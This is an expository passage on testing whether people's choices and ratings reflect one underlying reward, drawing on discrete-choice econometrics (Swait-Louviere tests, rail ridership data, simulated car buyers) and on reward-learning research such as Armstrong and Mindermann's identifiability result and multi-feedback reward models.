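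Charles Spearman's 1904 correction estimates how strongly two sets of scores would correlate without noise. On MovieLens, repeat ratings have a correlation of 0.86. Suppose a second mode of feedback is equally reliable. If both modes reflected the same reward, the correlation between them should also be 0.86. If it were only 0.60, the underlying scores would have a correlation of 0.60/0.86, or about 0.70, and noise could not explain the remaining disagreement.

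Loomes and Pogrebna found a correlation of only 0.17 between the stated and choice-based values of the £50 bet. By the same formula, noise alone could explain this only if the choice-based values had a reliability of about 0.03, which would make them almost entirely random. This test can give the wrong result if people remember their earlier answers, because each mode then looks more reliable than it is and ordinary noise between the modes looks like a mode effect.

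### Comparing what matters in each mode

Many datasets contain no repeats, but a model can use the items' features instead. Suppose the reward of a film is a weighted sum of its humour, suspense and length. A modeller can estimate the MovieLens member's weights separately from her choices and from her ratings. More noise in a mode shrinks all its estimated weights by the same factor, because the model measures them in units of that mode's noise. If her choices give weights of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.4, and her ratings are twice as noisy, the ratings should give 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2.

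If the ratings instead give 0.6, 0.4 and +0.2, she avoids long films when she chooses but rates them higher for their length, and no amount of noise can explain the change from −0.4 to +0.2.

Researchers in marketing and transport have used this idea since the early 1990s. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that few marketing researchers who analysed choices recognised that the unit of utility depends on the error variance. Two groups with identical tastes can therefore appear to have different weights. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, recommended plotting one mode's weights against the other's. If the modes differ only in noise, the points lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the noise ratio.

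Estimated weights never lie exactly on a line, so the plot cannot show whether a departure is larger than chance would produce. Swait and Louviere's test can. For K shared features, it works as follows:

1. Fit the choices and the ratings separately. This gives K weights for each, or 2K in total, and two log-likelihoods, which the modeller adds together.
2. Fit both at once with a single set of K weights and one free number, μ, that multiplies all of them in the second mode. This takes K + 1 parameters.
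3. Subtract the joint log-likelihood from the separate total, and double the result.
4. Compare this statistic with a chi-square distribution with 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom.

The separate fits can never do worse, because they have more free parameters. If the modes differ only in noise, the statistic averages K − 1 in large samples, and a much larger value is evidence against a shared reward. With one feature there are no degrees of freedom, because some μ can always turn one weight into another of the same sign, just as some β always fits in the example of the two films. Each further feature adds a way for the modes to disagree that μ cannot account for.

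Hensher and colleagues leave constants out of the comparison. A constant captures the average effect of everything the model omits, such as a rater's generosity, and this effect may differ between modes even when tastes don't. They fit ratings with category cutoffs, so the test doesn't assume the stars are evenly spaced.

### Actual journeys and stated ones

Much of this work concerns travel. Records of actual journeys show what people do, but only with the services that exist. The faster option also often costs more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and money. Survey questions about hypothetical services avoid both problems, but people may not do what they say. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed fitting both kinds of data together while allowing for bias and extra random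 error in the survey answers.

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a route that took two to three hours by train and four to six by bus or car. A railway wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more trains with high-grade carriages. The researchers used 255 actual journeys by people who had a choice of transport. Bus and car passengers had also ranked the three kinds of transport under up to four scenarios, such as faster trains or more high-grade ones, and their first choices provided another 434 answers. The model was

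utility in actual journeys = w·x + a·v + error

utility in stated answers = w·x + g·z + error

Here x contains the shared features, and w contains their weights. The features in v affect only actual journeys, while z contains whatever is specific to the survey, including its biases. The ratio μ is the standard deviation of the error in actual journeys divided by that in stated answers, so μ below 1 means the stated answers are noisier.

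The table gives the weights of the four shared features, with time in hours and cost in thousands of yen.

| Feature | Actual journeys alone | Stated answers alone | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the main journey, business trips | −0.458 | −0.370 | −0.270 |
| Time getting to and from the station or stop, business trips | −0.973 | 0.232 | −0.143 |
| Cost, all trips | −0.402 | −0.336 | −0.294 |
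| Additional effect of cost, business trips | 0.102 | −0.551 | −0.187 |

Two of the four weights change sign between the separate fits. Dividing the weight of time by the weight of cost gives the value of an hour saved, and the noise parameter cancels in the division. For business trips, this value is about 1,500 yen when estimated from actual journeys and 400 yen when estimated from stated answers. The joint fit gives 560 yen.

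Morikawa and colleagues do not report the test of equal tastes, but it can be calculated from their log-likelihoods. These total −420.43 for the separate fits and −427.59 for the joint fit, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 14.3. With four shared features, the test has three degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 7.8. If tastes were equal, a value as large as 14.3 would occur only about once in 400 tests, so the test rejects equal tastes. The fitted μ did not reveal this difference, because it was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, and the two kinds of data therefore looked about equally noisy.

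The true significance is probably weaker, because about 114 people gave the 434 stated answers, and answers from the same person are not independent. The disagreement may also be between people rather than modes, since train passengers made more than half of the actual journeys and the researchers did not use their stated answers.

### How often the test finds a difference

Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen tests of proportional weights, across different places and kinds of data, with "few serious rejections". In one, Morikawa compared actual choices between rail and car in the Netherlands with graded comparisons of the two, and found that the weights were proportional, with a ratio of 0.27. Hensher and colleagues take this to mean that the error variance was about four times as large in the graded comparisons. By their own formula, however, the ratio applies to standard deviations,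 so the error's standard deviation was 3.7 times as large and its variance nearly 14 times. Hensher and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a real difference in preferences should first show that noise cannot explain it.

A failure to reject proportionality is weak evidence for it when the samples are small. Many of these tests also compared one kind of choice with another, and a survey choice is more like a choice at a ticket office than a star rating is. Results are less favourable when the methods differ more. *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* reports on seven groups of people who valued the same good, one through an actual purchase and six through different hypothetical questions. After allowing each method its own noise, the study could not reject common preferences for four of the seven methods, and possibly a fifth. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis*, Boyle,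 Holmes and colleagues (2001) asked separate groups to rate the options, rank them or choose one. They then converted the ratings into rankings and choices to see whether these gave the same estimates as the real ones. They concluded that the three formats had not been shown to agree.

The test can also wrongly reject equal tastes or miss a real difference, as Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) showed with simulated car buyers in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*. They knew the buyers' true weights, so they could plant a difference between survey answers and purchases and check whether the test found it. They ran the test at a level where it should wrongly reject equal tastes 10% of the time.

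When tastes were the same in the survey and the showroom, the test rejected equal tastes in 11% of simulations, close to the intended rate. When people in the survey valued a feature at twice what they would pay in a showroom, the test rejected equal tastes every time. The next simulations added a feature that buyers noticed but the model left out, such as styling. Good styling raised the price, so buyers of expensive cars seemed to care less about money than they did, and the purchases also overstated the value of the other feature. The survey and the purchases now overstated that value by about the same amount, and the rejection rate fell to 12%, because comparing two sources cannot reveal a bias they share.

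In another simulation, the survey understated the value while the purchases overstated it. The test always rejected equal tastes, yet the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from either source alone. A rejection therefore shows that the sources disagree, but pooling them may still improve the estimate.

The failure most relevant to reward learning occurred when all 1,000 simulated purchases were choices from the same set of cars. The test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of equal tastes in 81% of simulations. Every buyer saw the same styling, so the error from leaving it out of the model was the same in every choice and did not average out. A dataset with thousands of judgments of the same few language-model answers could have the same problem. The solution would be to add more answers rather than more judgments of the same ones.

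### Predicting one mode from the other

A neural network that predicts reward from text has no short list of weights to compare. But a modeller can train one network on choices and another on ratings, then test both with each kind of feedback to see whether each network outperforms the other on the kind it was trained on. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers.

A comparison that uses only one of the two tests can mislead. If the network trained on ratings predicts choices poorly, the ratings may reflect a different reward, or there may have been too few of them. The repeat answers also help here, because they show how well even a perfect model could predict such noisy choices.

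When a pooled model fits poorly, its errors can show where the ratings and choices disagree. For each film, a modeller subtracts the predicted average rating from the actual one, and does the same for the share of comparisons that the film wins. Noise alone scatters these residuals around zero whatever the film is like, while a mode effect makes them vary with the film's features. If the member gives long films credit when she rates but avoids them when she chooses, long films will have higher ratings and fewer wins than the model predicts. The errors go in opposite directions because the fitted reward is a compromise between the modes.

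Residuals that follow the predicted reward, such as ratings that are too low for all the best films, more likely come from a wrong link function or the upper limit of the star scale. Residuals can also depend on content. For Zerman and colleagues' videos, the line relating ratings to comparison scores differed from scene to scene. The method depends on guessing which features to examine, and testing 20 irrelevant ones at the 5% level will produce about one apparent pattern by chance. A modeller should therefore check any pattern on new items.

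### A reward with a bias for each mode

A richer model can include the disagreement instead of treating it as error. Each mode responds to the reward plus a bias of its own:

value behind choices of A = r(A) + b₁(A)

value behind ratings of A = r(A) + b₂(A)

The biases may depend on features such as length, and β and σ still describe the scatter around the resulting values. This model can represent a person whose choices and ratings are each consistent but disagree with each other.

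We cannot tell from the likelihood which of a person's answers to believe. For any function h, adding h(A) to every reward and subtracting it from both biases leaves the sum of the reward and each bias unchanged for every item, so every answer keeps the same probability.

Suppose the member's ratings put the thriller 0.5 stars ahead, while her choices, converted to stars, put the comedy 0.4 ahead. One explanation is that the thriller is better by 0.5 and her choices are biased against it by 0.9. Another is that the comedy is better by 0.4 and her ratings favour the thriller by 0.9. The thriller could also be better by three stars, with both her ratings and her choices biased against it. All of these explanations fit the data equally well, however many answers she gives. The data determine only the difference between the two biases, b₂ − b₁, which is 0.9 stars.

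Even that figure relies on converting choices into stars, which requires at least one feature whose bias is the same in both modes. Suppose ratings give humour a weight of 1 star and suspense a weight of 2, while choices give each a weight of 2 in units of choice noise. If the true weight for humour is the same in both modes, β is 2 and the choices imply a weight of only 1 star for suspense. If the weight for suspense is the same, β is 1 and the weights for humour differ instead. Both versions fit perfectly, so a modeller who lets every feature have a bias cannot estimate β.

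Adding a third mode, such as pricing, does not settle whether choices or ratings are biased. Even if prices agree with ratings and not with choices, people typically price and rate one item at a time, which could bias both answers in the same way.

### Deciding which mode to believe

The usual solution is to treat one mode as the reference and set its bias to zero. Morikawa and colleagues chose actual journeys because the railway wanted to forecast them. They kept separate constants for the survey and dropped these from the forecast, but still used the stated answers to help estimate the weights of time and cost. For a film service, the member's choices are the natural reference if the aim is to predict what she will pick tonight, but the ratings she gives afterwards may be better if the aim is to recommend something she will be glad to have watched.

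A reference mode cannot reveal bias in a weight that it has too little data to estimate. Few high-grade trains were running, so the weight for increasing their number, 0.520, came entirely from the survey. That weight may include a tendency to overstate how readily people would switch to rail, which the data could not separate from real preference. Morikawa and colleagues kept it in the forecast, which predicted about 289,000 additional rail trips a year, an increase of 5.4%, if the number of high-grade trains rose from four to 13 a day. They treated the survey's constants as bias and respondents' enthusiasm for better trains as preference, a sensible division that rests on judgment.

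Helveston and colleagues argue that neither purchases nor survey answers should be treated as the gold standard, since purchases can mislead a modeller who does not observe what buyers noticed. They also propose measuring how much of the Fisher information about each weight comes from each source. In one simulation, raising the number of survey answers from 750 to 3,000 increased the survey's share from 41% to 81%, and the pooled estimate moved towards the survey's value. If the modeller does not choose a reference mode, the pooled estimate in effect favours the source with more information.

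Shrinkage is a less rigid alternative. The modeller gives each bias a prior that pulls it towards zero, with a standard deviation of τ₁ for choices and τ₂ for ratings. With plenty of data and no strong prior on the reward, the ratings' share of the gap is τ₂²/(τ₁² + τ₂²). If the two priors are equally wide, the model assigns half of the member's 0.9-star gap to each mode, and the thriller ends up ahead by 0.05. If τ₂ is twice τ₁, the model assigns four fifths of the gap to the ratings, and the comedy leads by 0.22. More answers would measure the gap more precisely but would not change how the model divides it. Shrinkage is still useful when there are many features, because it keeps the estimated biases small unless the data require larger ones.

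Evidence from outside the two modes can justify a particular division. In tasks such as judging ages, researchers can measure each mode's bias against the correct answers. For films, they could check whether the member finishes what she starts, or ask her the next day whether she regrets the evening. They could also show her the conflict and let her think it over. Each of these is another feedback mode that may have its own biases, so it helps only if there is reason to think it lacks the bias in question. Reflection may also fail to resolve the conflict. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer pressed the student about his prices, he understood the inconsistency and kept both answers.

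### Preferences and errors in general

The trouble with bias terms is a special case of a broader result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner, the planner being the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and so contains all of the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, that behaviour rules out no reward, because every reward is consistent with it if the planner ignores the reward and always does what the person does. Asking for ratings as well as choices doesn't change this, because ratings are also behaviour.

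When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she does. In another, she wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.

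Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse both the tastes and the biases in a plausible account of the member, we get one in which she wants the worst films and reliably fails to get them. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. An observer who acted on the reversed reward would harm her a great deal.

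These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a reward, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which cannot come from observation alone. Pooled models contain many of these. Requiring β to be positive excludes the member who wants the worst films, and setting the bias of one mode to zero picks out one reward from all those that fit. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But in a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found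 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### A separate reward model for each mode

A modeller can also postpone the decision by fitting a separate reward model to each kind of feedback. The disagreement then stays visible, at the cost of dividing the data. Metz and colleagues did this with six simulated types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks:

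- ratings from 1 to 10 of short segments of behaviour
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a segment with a better one
- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations
- comparisons of two descriptions

The researchers trained a reward model on each type, using 10,000 answers or nearly that many, and then used each model to train an agent. The two types based on descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice, were not clearly the best.

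An agent needs one reward to act on, so separate reward models still have to be combined. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six of their models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the average did as well as the best single feedback type. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the typical single type. They also tried giving more weight to models whose predictions were less uncertain. This has the same weakness as a noise parameter, because a feedback type with a large, consistent bias can produce a model with very low uncertainty.

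Their results also show that reward models can disagree without it mattering in practice. In the Humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with learned rewards that correlated weakly with the true reward, while in Ant the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. It is therefore worth checking whether two rewards would lead to different actions before trying to resolve a conflict between modes.

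The experiments could not show whether choosing and rating disagree. Metz and colleagues calculated each segment's total discounted true reward, sorted the totals into ten equal intervals to get the ratings, and took the comparisons from the same totals. Without added noise, a segment with a higher rating therefore always won its comparison, so any mode effect a test detected between these two types would come from noise, rounding or chance. Demonstrations and corrections came from imperfect trained agents, so they could depart from the true reward, but those departures reflect the agents' limits rather than how people answer.

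Researchers can build a mode effect into a simulation, as Helveston and colleagues did with their car buyers. Metz and colleagues explored scoring a segment by how far it fell short of what an expert would have achieved, since people seem to judge behaviour against their expectations. Using that score for ratings and the total reward for comparisons would have given the two modes different standards, although the two measures were closely related in the walking tasks. Such a simulation could show whether a method detects and copes with a conflict of a given size, but measuring the size of the conflict in people requires data from people who answer in both modes.
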